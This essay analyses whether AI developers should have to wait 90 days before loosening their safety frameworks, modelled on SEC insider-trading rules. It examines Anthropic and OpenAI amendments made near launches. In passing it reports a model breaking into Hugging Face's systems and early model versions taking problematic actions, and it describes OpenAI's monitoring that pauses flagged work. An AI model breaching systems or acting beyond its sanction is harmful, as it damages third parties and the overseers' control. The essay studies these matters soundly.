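On 5 June, the developer in the earlier example publishes an amended framework that raises the threshold on its biology test from 50% to 70%. Under the translated rule, it must also publish a signed statement that an unreleased model scored 58% on the test two days earlier. The 90-day cooling-off period ends on 3 September. To use the new threshold on that date, the developer must publish its full evaluation of the model by 4 August.

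The 50% threshold applies until the looser one takes effect, so the launch planned for 1 July cannot go ahead with the existing safeguards. The stricter safeguards take four months to install and would be ready on 5 October if work began at once. Waiting for the looser threshold would still be about a month faster.

On 1 July the developer adds a commitment to repeat the biology test every month. Because this tightens the commitments, it applies immediately and does not affect the date of 3 September.

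On 20 July an improved version of the model scores 72%, above even the pending threshold. Two days later, the developer raises the pending threshold from 70% to 80%. This further loosening restarts the wait, so no looser threshold can apply before 20 October. The developer must also publish its evaluation of the improved model by 20 September. If it began installing the stricter safeguards in June, they will be ready 15 days before the 80% threshold takes effect, so it will launch sooner by keeping its original promise than by waiting for the looser threshold.

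The rules would have allowed the developer to leave the first amendment unchanged, launch the original model on 3 September, and only then publish the 80% threshold, which would have taken effect on 2 December. The public would have had 90 days' notice of each change, and the improved model would still have needed the stricter safeguards for any launch before 2 December.

### When amendments take effect now

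Anthropic's policy sets no minimum interval between publishing a change and acting under it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On timing, Anthropic commits only that "we will publicly share the updated version prior to or on its effective date". The October 2024 version was slightly stricter, since the company promised to update the public text before any changes took effect, but it also set no minimum notice period.

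The board can refuse a change it thinks unjustified, and it may know about unreleased models when it decides. But board approval gives people outside the company no time to react. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, which may have different terms for amendments.

### Proposals for notice or delay

In May 2025, after Anthropic narrowed a security requirement shortly before announcing that a new model would need the protections in question, Greenblatt (2024) suggested something close to a cooling-off period in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a discussion thread that he has continued to add to. He wanted a norm against substantially weakening a safety policy just as it is about to apply. He argued that safety policies are useful largely because people can comment on them in advance and press for better ones, and that people may not have time to understand a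 last-minute change and respond. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes break the norm, but thought that it should then give a satisfactory explanation.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replied to him, was at first inclined to defend late changes. But he conceded that outsiders struggle to tell a fair judgement from a biased one, and saw this as a major reason to consider alternatives to voluntary policies. After Greenblatt explained the value of advance comment, Cotton-Barratt suggested that developers should state in their policies how they will make changes, and perhaps allow a period for public comments before changes take effect. He thought even a short period might help.

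A comment period works only if outsiders use it, and some are equipped to. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard on which the group tracks changes to companies' safety policies. With advance notice, the group could question a change before the launch instead of afterwards. A cooling-off period would give such groups the same opportunity, but it would also hold back the developer even if nobody commented, so it has to last longer. A few weeks may be enough to read and criticize a new threshold, but the delay removes the developer's advantage only if it lasts until the developer's private knowledge has become public or lost its value. Cotton-Barratt's suggestion therefore supports advance notice much more clearly than it supports 90 days, and he did not propose tying the period to the publication of test results.

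## The case against copying the SEC's rule

### The SEC left companies out

An AI developer is a company, and the SEC's cooling-off period doesn't apply to companies. The agency had proposed a 30-day wait for share buybacks because it worried that directors who knew of unannounced good news might have the company buy shares from shareholders who didn't know the price was likely to rise.

Companies often buy back shares through trading plans, which let them buy even when their insiders may not trade freely. Critics said the wait would disrupt these purchases. The New York Stock Exchange and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell added that companies would have to buy in shorter periods, which could make share prices more volatile. Others argued that existing law already protected investors. The Council of Institutional Investors supported the wait, and the association of state securities regulators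 wanted to extend it to 120 days.

The SEC decided not to adopt a cooling-off period for companies "at this time," saying the question needed further consideration. It noted that many companies already waited voluntarily, which might greatly reduce the risk to investors, although their practices varied. It also exempted companies from the limits on overlapping and single-trade plans but still required them to act in good faith.

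If the SEC wanted more study before restraining companies, even after two decades of trading under the rule, a regulator with only a few years of amended AI frameworks to examine has more reason to hesitate. Delaying a company's plans also affects more people than delaying an executive's stock sale, which mainly affects the executive. A postponed model launch also affects customers and employees who had no part in changing the framework.

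The SEC exempted companies from the cooling-off period, but a company that knows important unpublished news must still disclose it or refrain from buying its own shares. A developer that loosens its safety framework has no equivalent duty, so the same exemption would leave it much freer than a company buying back shares. The SEC's original worry also applies to AI developers, because executives whose pay depends on a launch could loosen the framework in the company's name. A developer amends its framework a few times a year, so a wait would disrupt it less than it would disrupt a company that buys shares every week.

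Companies and other organizations have another defence to insider trading, which requires no waiting period. They can show that the person who made the investment decision didn't know the inside information, and that the organization had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. An AI developer could try something similar by keeping test results from the people who set its thresholds. This would be difficult, since the staff best able to write a threshold for biological knowledge are probably those who test models for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive proposes changes to the framework, and he can hardly be kept ignorant of the next launch.

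### When the change has a good reason

An executive who sells before bad news shifts a loss from herself to the buyer, whereas a developer that loosens its safety framework may be improving it. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework is a good test of this argument because the company explained its reasons at length. The next section discusses the timing of that rewrite.

Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. The rewrite removed that language and turned a demanding security standard, meant to stop foreign states from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, report that Anthropic's main reason was the competitive problem described earlier. If it paused while less responsible developers carried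 on, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive to deceive itself and not declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The company also considered it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for capabilities well beyond those of its current models.

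Anthropic had hoped that frameworks like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company said that this had happened only in part. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes it as saying that governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first.

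Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also valued the new risk reports. But they worried that other developers would weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. They added that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

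A harsher critic, the blogger thezvi, thanked Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for announcing the change before breaking the old commitments in practice. He still considered the change a breach of promises that people had relied on, and thought it would make future cooperation between developers and governments harder.

Even if Anthropic's reasons were good, that alone wouldn't justify exempting it from a wait, because the SEC also makes an executive wait when she is selling shares to buy a house. But her delay mostly hurts her, while a delay to a sound safety policy could hurt the public. If Anthropic is right that everyone is less safe when it falls behind, holding it back would also harm other people. In this instance the harm would probably have been small, because Anthropic was responding to problems that had built up over years.

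A more serious difficulty is that a cooling-off period could strengthen a developer's incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold. A developer that wants to launch next week gains nothing from an amendment that takes effect in three months. But it could decide that its model falls just short of the existing threshold, which requires no amendment. Only someone outside the company who can check the test results could prevent this.

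The developer might also use an exception in its framework. In 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended this to cases in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If amendments had to wait but exceptions didn't, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to use the exception instead of amending its published promises. Williams and Freund thought this was worse than amending the policy, because it would tempt Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

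A regulator could close this route by also making the developer wait before using an exception. That would be reasonable for an exception based on competitors' safeguards, but it would defeat the purpose of one meant for emergencies. The rule would therefore need an emergency exception of its own, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when it applied.

### Mistakes in the framework

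Developers write their frameworks before they fully understand the models the frameworks will apply to. A spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had always expected to have to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy".

Some early commitments were hard to keep for reasons unrelated to any launch. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic said it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. It believed the new tasks were better, but acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment before the switch. The policy also mentioned a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict from its tests how a model would behave across that margin. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

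Anthropic had to correct its February 2026 rewrite after just over five weeks. One threshold concerned a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate. Because progress also depends on computing power, a model could double researchers' productivity, and so meet the threshold on the rejected reading, without doubling the overall rate of progress.

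Under the test proposed earlier, the clarification would probably count as a loosening, because a reasonable reader could have thought the old text was stricter. It then could not have taken effect until at least 1 July, even though Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. If a model had doubled researchers' productivity in May, Anthropic might have had to treat it as crossing a threshold the company had never meant to set at that level.

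A cooling-off period that applied only to loosening a framework would delay fixing only the mistakes that make it too strict. These mistakes usually waste the developer's time and money without endangering anyone, but there are exceptions. If Anthropic was right that testing every three months produced rushed work, keeping that schedule for another 90 days could have produced one more poor set of tests. Replacing a test is easier, since the developer can run both the old and new tests until the wait ends. Neither solution helps with a commitment the developer can't meet, such as a safety margin it can't measure.

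A regulator could allow a faster correction if an independent reviewer agreed that the old text was wrong. The SEC rejected a comparable exception for executives in financial hardship because it would have had to examine each person's finances. But its rule covers many people. In 2021, about 7,200 companies filed annual or quarterly reports, and about 54,000 people and organizations filed reports of insiders' trades. Williams and Freund count only 12 AI developers with safety frameworks, so reviewing their amendments individually would be much more practical.

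Many requests for a quick correction would look suspicious, because a developer seldom needs one unless the old text is about to restrict one of its models, which is also when it has most reason to invent a mistake. But the reviewer could judge the correction without knowing the developer's motive. In the earlier example of the biology test, biologists could examine the answers of a model scoring 58% to judge whether it is dangerous. This would take time, and some questions would have no clear answer. In those cases, the ordinary wait should apply.

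### Fewer or vaguer commitments

A developer may decide not to make a promise that would be hard to withdraw. Critics of the SEC's proposed 120-day wait made a similar objection, and the SEC accepted that some executives would give up trading plans. Executives might also ask for more of their pay in cash. The agency acknowledged that the rule would do less to reduce insider trading if executives traded outside the plans.

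The SEC had some reason to worry that a long cooling-off period would discourage executives from using trading plans, since 67% of respondents to a 2021 industry survey reported periods of 60 days or less. The SEC still expected most executives to accept a 90-day minimum to get the plans' legal protection. A later section examines whether they did.

AI developers have no comparable reason to accept a waiting period, because a safety framework does not protect them against a legal charge in the way that a trading plan protects an executive against a charge of insider trading. Some laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, now draw on the frameworks, but a developer may be able to satisfy them with a different document. Anthropic, for instance, has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, so it could make its voluntary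 policy as vague as it liked.

Anthropic loosened its promises even though no cooling-off period applied. Its safety policy, rewritten in February 2026, specified safeguards only for the next level of capability. The old policy had extended two levels ahead, although it never clearly defined the more distant standards. In a second post about the rewrite, thezvi called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company could change it at any time. A compulsory wait before such changes would give other developers another reason to write similarly loose policies.

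The loss would be smaller than this suggests, because a promise that a developer can withdraw overnight is of little use to the people relying on it. If developers kept only the commitments they were willing to honour for another 90 days, outsiders would at least know which commitments those were.

Developers can also set precise goals without promising to meet them. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in a scheme that pays people for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system's results with the participants'. Outsiders could see what the system was supposed to achieve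 and by when, although Anthropic had made no binding commitment. This approach works less well for a promise not to release a dangerous model, because people need to know what the developer will do even if keeping the promise becomes expensive.

Firm commitments may also help developers recruit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's success, and the effect may weaken if recruits see developers abandon their commitments. An advantage in recruiting is a much less certain reward than a legal defence. The risk of discouraging commitments is therefore greater for AI developers than it was for executives,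 at least if the wait applies only to developers who choose to publish a framework. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring every leading developer to publish specific thresholds, or by giving some legal benefit to those that do.

### Competitors that don't wait

A developer could lose customers during a cooling-off period even if its framework contained no mistakes. While it waited to use a looser threshold, a competitor with no such rule could release a similar model. A better procedure for correcting errors would not solve this problem.

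Anthropic recently accepted some delay without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows human intentions and values. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The rise doesn't show that delay costs a company little, since investors may have been reacting to other news, such as rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly". He also said that smaller research projects, which continued during the pause, would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*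 (2026).

Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. These waits apply to using a model rather than loosening a framework, but the difference in length suggests that a company will accept only a much shorter wait when its competitors don't have to wait. Amodei argues that only legislation can secure wide compliance.

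The SEC exempted no category of public company from its rule, and expected this to limit any effect on companies' competition for talented staff. A cooling-off period imposed on every American AI developer would remove much of the objection about competition, but it would not bind developers in China. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export restrictions.

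## Have AI developers loosened commitments just before a launch?

Greenblatt proposed his norm against late changes because of one episode at Anthropic in May 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have also changed their frameworks in the weeks before other launches. The table lists the main cases by date. Some of these changes clarified or tightened the rules, so the timing alone doesn't show that a developer loosened its commitments.

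| Change | Model released afterwards | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic allows six months between its main evaluations instead of three (15 October 2024) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 October 2024) | 7 |
| Anthropic replaces its promise to define the next safety level in advance (31 March 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | 52 |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (15 April 2025) | o3 (16 April 2025) | 1 |
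| Anthropic narrows its security standard (14 May 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | 8 |
| Anthropic rewrites its framework (24 February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners (7 April 2026) | 42 |
| Anthropic clarifies its AI research threshold (2 April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners (7 April 2026) | 5 |
| Anthropic revises its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (26 May 2026) | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) | 14 |
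| OpenAI announces stricter controls on development (18 August 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 16 |

The October 2024 change almost certainly did not help the launch that followed it. Anthropic had just finished a round of evaluations, so even the old three-month schedule would not have required another that week.

### The security standard for Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic's framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Anthropic, all its earlier models had run at ASL-2, which included defences against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights. ASL-3 called for protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. The company had to apply ASL-3 to any model that reached certain thresholds or that it had not yet shown to be far enough below them.

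A footnote listed attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Until 14 May 2025, it explicitly listed only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. That day, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to "sophisticated insiders", which included employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic logged the change as a minor revision and eight days later released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

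Greenblatt doubted that the change was minor. He guessed that the new category might include a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing the weights may not be able to stop outsiders either. Anthropic argued that stolen weights added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address, which were amateurs getting help with weapons and AI systems doing the work of junior researchers. Greenblatt had some sympathy with this argument for weapons but not for AI research, because a less careful group could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

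Anthropic knew which model was coming when it amended the ASL-3 standard on 14 May. By the time it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had acknowledged that its next models might need ASL-3, and it says it chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 "in the lead up to" the release. If it made that choice before 14 May, it amended the standard knowing that the standard was about to apply. Otherwise, it made the choice in the last eight days before the launch. Greenblatt hoped Anthropic had not postponed the decision until the standard was weaker, because that would have been especially bad.

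Whether the launch would have breached the old footnote depends on how good Anthropic's security was on 22 May. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including early limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems and a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. It also said it would keep improving protection against "more sophisticated insider threats", much the same area the new footnote had just exempted. This fits Greenblatt's suspicion that the defences Anthropic had ready met the new standard but not the old one.

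But a company can meet a standard and still want to improve. Greenblatt himself suggested innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that satisfied the old footnote but cost too much to keep up. He didn't think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous. His main complaint was that outsiders had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Opus 4 also raised a question about Anthropic's September 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A company that keeps such a promise can't tailor the next set of rules to a model it has already built.

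On the day of the launch, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, reported that Anthropic's current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but maintained that the original promise went further. It also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is nearing a threshold, which Anthropic was supposed to define before it trained an ASL-3 model.

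The promise seems to have ended on 31 March 2025, not in October 2024, the date the spokesperson pointed to. Anthropic's log for that day records a new general commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moves to stronger safeguards, and a reader commenting on Lovely's article identified this as the replacement. The launch of Opus 4 would probably have breached the 2023 text, at least on the warning sign evaluations. Anthropic could reply that it applied ASL-3 only as a precaution, without concluding that the model needed it.

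When Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny, the spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time and said it had "a defined process" for updates. Anthropic does have such a process, but it did not include telling readers plainly that the promise had been removed. Obsolete found the change discussed in a marked-up PDF but not in the summaries on the main page. The change also came 52 days before the launch, so anyone looking only at the last two weeks before a launch would miss it, although it is easier to connect to Opus 4 than many later changes.

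### The 2026 rewrite and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's rewritten framework took effect on 24 February 2026. On the same day, the company made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its own staff, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety. Anthropic published the system card 42 days later, when it gave the model to selected partners.

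Anthropic had already seen early signs during training that the model had very strong general capabilities. It was concerned enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

It is less clear that the old framework would have held the model back. It required an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. This was a written argument identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. Two weeks later it had a considerably stronger model and a new threshold, which was compressing two years of AI progress into one.

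Anthropic concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview did not cross the new threshold. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but the company attributed them to causes other than research accelerated by AI. That conclusion doesn't establish whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's work, which was the test in the old policy. If it could, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case. The company published a separate update on alignment risks for Mythos Preview anyway, so the old requirement might have delayed the model without blocking it.

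The old policy would have been much harder to satisfy if Mythos Preview had reached the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, because Anthropic expected that threshold to require the next, stricter level of safeguards. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even after a general release of the model.

Anthropic released the model only to organizations that would use it for cyber defence, and said that its framework had not required this restriction. A company that had loosened its policy to sell a model quickly would be unlikely to restrict the model voluntarily. But Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since February, and the company reported that some of these versions had taken problematic actions. If Anthropic benefited from the timing of the policy rewrite, it was probably through its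 own use of the model rather than through sales.

Anthropic didn't mention any particular model when it explained the rewrite, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. Mythos Preview therefore probably didn't prompt the rewrite, but that doesn't explain why the new text took effect on the day staff got the model.

### The thresholds Anthropic revised in April and May 2026

Anthropic clarified its new AI research threshold on 2 April, after its staff had been using Mythos Preview for 37 days and five days before it published the model's system card. It chose to base the threshold on the overall rate of AI progress, and the system card judged the model on that reading. Under the reading Anthropic rejected, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold if it had made the company's researchers twice as productive.

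Anthropic called the clarification minor, and in the same version stated more clearly that it could pause development even when the policy didn't require it to. The original wording supports the company, since compressing two years of "AI progress" into one describes progress more naturally than productivity. Outsiders also raised the ambiguity. But Anthropic decided which reading was correct when it, unlike outsiders, could see how the model was affecting its own researchers. In July it clarified the same threshold again.

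On 26 May Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new version tracked the danger more closely. That could mean the threshold was raised or lowered. Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single new model. In their system card, Anthropic (2026) said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. For such a model, the threshold's exact wording mattered. The revision would have helped the launch only if it raised the threshold and Mythos 5 fell between the old level and the new one.

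### OpenAI's 2025 framework and o3

OpenAI's first safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was described in its own text as "a living document". OpenAI replaced it on 15 April 2025, one day before releasing o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI clearly had o3 in mind. *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the new version, gives o3 as an example of a model that the framework covers, and uses the step from o1 to o3 to illustrate how fast an AI system might have to improve its successors to reach the highest threshold for self-improvement.

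The clearest loosening came when OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI said the framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It would address persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi was not convinced. He agreed that society must deal with much of the problem but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. He quoted the old framework's highest threshold, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

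The 2025 text also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

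Other parts of the revision were improvements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for showing that safeguards sufficiently reduce a risk. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But the reviewer thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

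OpenAI probably needed none of these changes to release o3. It wrote in the new framework that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of the models' own limitations. Under the old framework, those areas included persuasion. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk ratings because they had played no operational role, so a persuasion rating would have mattered only if o3 had reached "high". OpenAI's account implies that none of its models had reached that level. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, but if its account is correct, the change with the shortest gap in the table wasn't required for the launch.

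### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before.

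OpenAI then made its rules stricter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It also extended automated monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an existing OpenAI model, and to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company trying to make a launch easier would not take on these extra restrictions and computing demands.

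OpenAI also promised to revise the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented all this as a general tightening of its standards, not only as a response to one of its models breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its existing 2025 Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The framework still applied, since OpenAI (2026) had called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks as recently as 28 May 2026.

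OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra but did not halt it entirely. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the framework. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model's release on 3 September, OpenAI paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards until it complied.

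OpenAI could say that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time each piece of work resumed, and that the framework did not require it to publish them first. A stricter reader might have expected OpenAI to add the Critical standard to the framework before training Astra any further. OpenAI didn't amend the old text, so the disagreement is about how to interpret it, and a developer that interprets its commitments generously has less need to loosen them.

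The promised revision of the Preparedness Framework took longer, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice, from isolating models during research to testing their alignment before staff use them. By then OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version.

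### How often a short gap would occur by chance

A single amendment made shortly before a launch is weak evidence that the two are linked, because the timing could be chance. If a developer releases a model every 56 days and amends its framework on a random date, the amendment has a 25% chance (14/56) of falling in the fortnight before a launch. If the developer launches something every two weeks, every amendment will fall within a fortnight of the next launch.

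Several short gaps are more suggestive than one. Five of Anthropic's changes in the table (October 2024, March and May 2025, and February and April 2026) loosened a commitment or could reasonably be said to have done so. Three of the five came within two weeks of a launch. If each change independently had a 25% chance of falling that close to a launch, three or more of the five would do so about 10% of the time. If the May 2026 revision to the weapons threshold was also a loosening, the count rises to four out of six, and the chance of four or more is about 4%.

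These figures could easily change. If Anthropic launched a model every 40 days, each change would have a 35% chance of falling in the fortnight before a launch, and three or more out of five would do so about 24% of the time. The count also leaves out the July 2026 revision, which loosened some provisions and tightened others. Larcker and colleagues looked for a pattern in more than 55,000 sales by insiders, and five or six amendments are too few for a comparable analysis.

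An honest developer is also unlikely to change its commitments at random times. Before a launch, staff test the new model against the thresholds and write up the results for publication, so they are most likely to discover then that a threshold is ambiguous or a test doesn't work. Honest corrections will therefore tend to come just before launches, for the same reason that self-serving ones do.

The chance that a loosening just before a launch is self-serving depends on how many honest ones also come then. Suppose that 20 of 100 loosenings are self-serving, and that all 20 come in the two weeks before a launch. If a quarter of the 80 honest ones also come in those two weeks, there are 20 of each kind, and a late loosening has a 50% chance of being self-serving. If half of the honest ones do, there are 20 self-serving loosenings and 40 honest ones, and the chance falls to a third. In both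 cases a late loosening deserves more suspicion than the average one, which has a 20% chance of being self-serving, but it is still at least as likely to be honest as self-serving.

### Whether knowledge of the model caused the change

A critic of a late change to a commitment may claim that it came shortly before a launch, that the developer knew of the coming model, or that this knowledge caused the change. Public dates establish the timing. The companies' own documents also show that they knew of Opus 4, Mythos Preview and o3 when they made the changes, as any company training a large model would.

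However, a developer can know that a model is coming without knowing that its old commitments will restrict it, whereas a finance chief who has seen the draft sales figures knows which way the share price is likely to move. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic had seen signs that Mythos Preview was very capable, but its staff were only beginning to use the model widely, so it may not have known how the model would compare with either the old thresholds or the new ones.

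The published documents do not show that knowledge of a model caused any of these changes, but internal records might. Drafts of the February 2026 rewrite that predate the first results from Mythos Preview would confirm that the model did not inspire it, and messages about the schedule would show whether the model influenced the date. An auditor could assess the May 2025 footnote without examining motives, by checking whether Anthropic's security on 22 May met the old standard. If it did, the company did not need the change to launch Opus 4.

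The SEC's awareness test for executives doesn't require proof that inside information caused a trade. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be to loosen its framework while aware that the old text was about to stop or delay a model. Anthropic's footnote is the most plausible example, because it narrowed a requirement that was about to apply for the first time, in an area where Anthropic admitted it still had work to do. The February 2026 rewrite is a weaker example. Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the old AI research threshold, but it might have met the old requirement with more paperwork. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework one day before releasing o3, but that doesn't seem to qualify.

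## How executives' trading changed after 2023

### Nearly everyone waited

Directors and officers obeyed the cooling-off period almost as soon as it applied to them. In *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025) compared share sales before and after 1 April 2023, using 174,634 sales from 2021 to 2024, slightly more than half of them under trading plans. The share of plan sales made within 90 days of the plan's adoption fell from 31.1% before that date to 1.7% after it. The drop was sudden, as the share had stayed at around 30% throughout the earlier period, even though the SEC's chairman had announced in June 2021 that he was considering a compulsory delay.

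Most sales that would once have come sooner now come 90 to 120 days after adoption, so many executives sell almost as soon as the rule lets them. Some of the remaining quick sales came from plans the SEC exempted because they predated the rule. Several hundred came from newer plans, and those sellers can't rely on the affirmative defence. On average, the shares they sold did not lag the market significantly afterwards, so there is little sign that they were acting on bad news. Large shareholders who are neither directors nor officers have to wait only 30 days, and they complied as well. The proportion of their plan sales made within 30 days fell from 10.4% to 0.4%.

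These percentages cover only sales for which the insider disclosed the plan's adoption date. Insiders disclosed it for about half of plan sales before the change, when disclosure was voluntary, and for about 80% afterwards. If insiders who sold soon after adopting a plan were more likely to omit the date, the earlier figure of 31.1% is too low. Larcker and colleagues had put that figure at 58%, using dates from compulsory notices that covered a narrower set of sales. The true drop may therefore have been larger than Kim and colleagues measured.

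Few executives gave up trading plans because of the 90-day wait, although critics had warned that it would drive them away. Plans accounted for 52.5% of insiders' sales before the change and 50.3% after it. The real decline was probably a little larger, because insiders did not have to tick a box to identify plan sales until 2023, and Kim and colleagues estimate that they misclassified at least 1,496 earlier plan sales as ordinary ones. But plans' share had been falling since its peak of 61% in the third quarter of 2021, well before the rule took effect. The SEC seems to have been right to expect that most executives would accept the wait in return for legal protection.

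### Whether sellers still avoided losses

An executive can wait 90 days and still profit from what she knew when she signed her trading plan. Researchers check for this by looking at how the shares performed after the sale. A higher abnormal return after insiders' sales suggests that they were exploiting less private knowledge.

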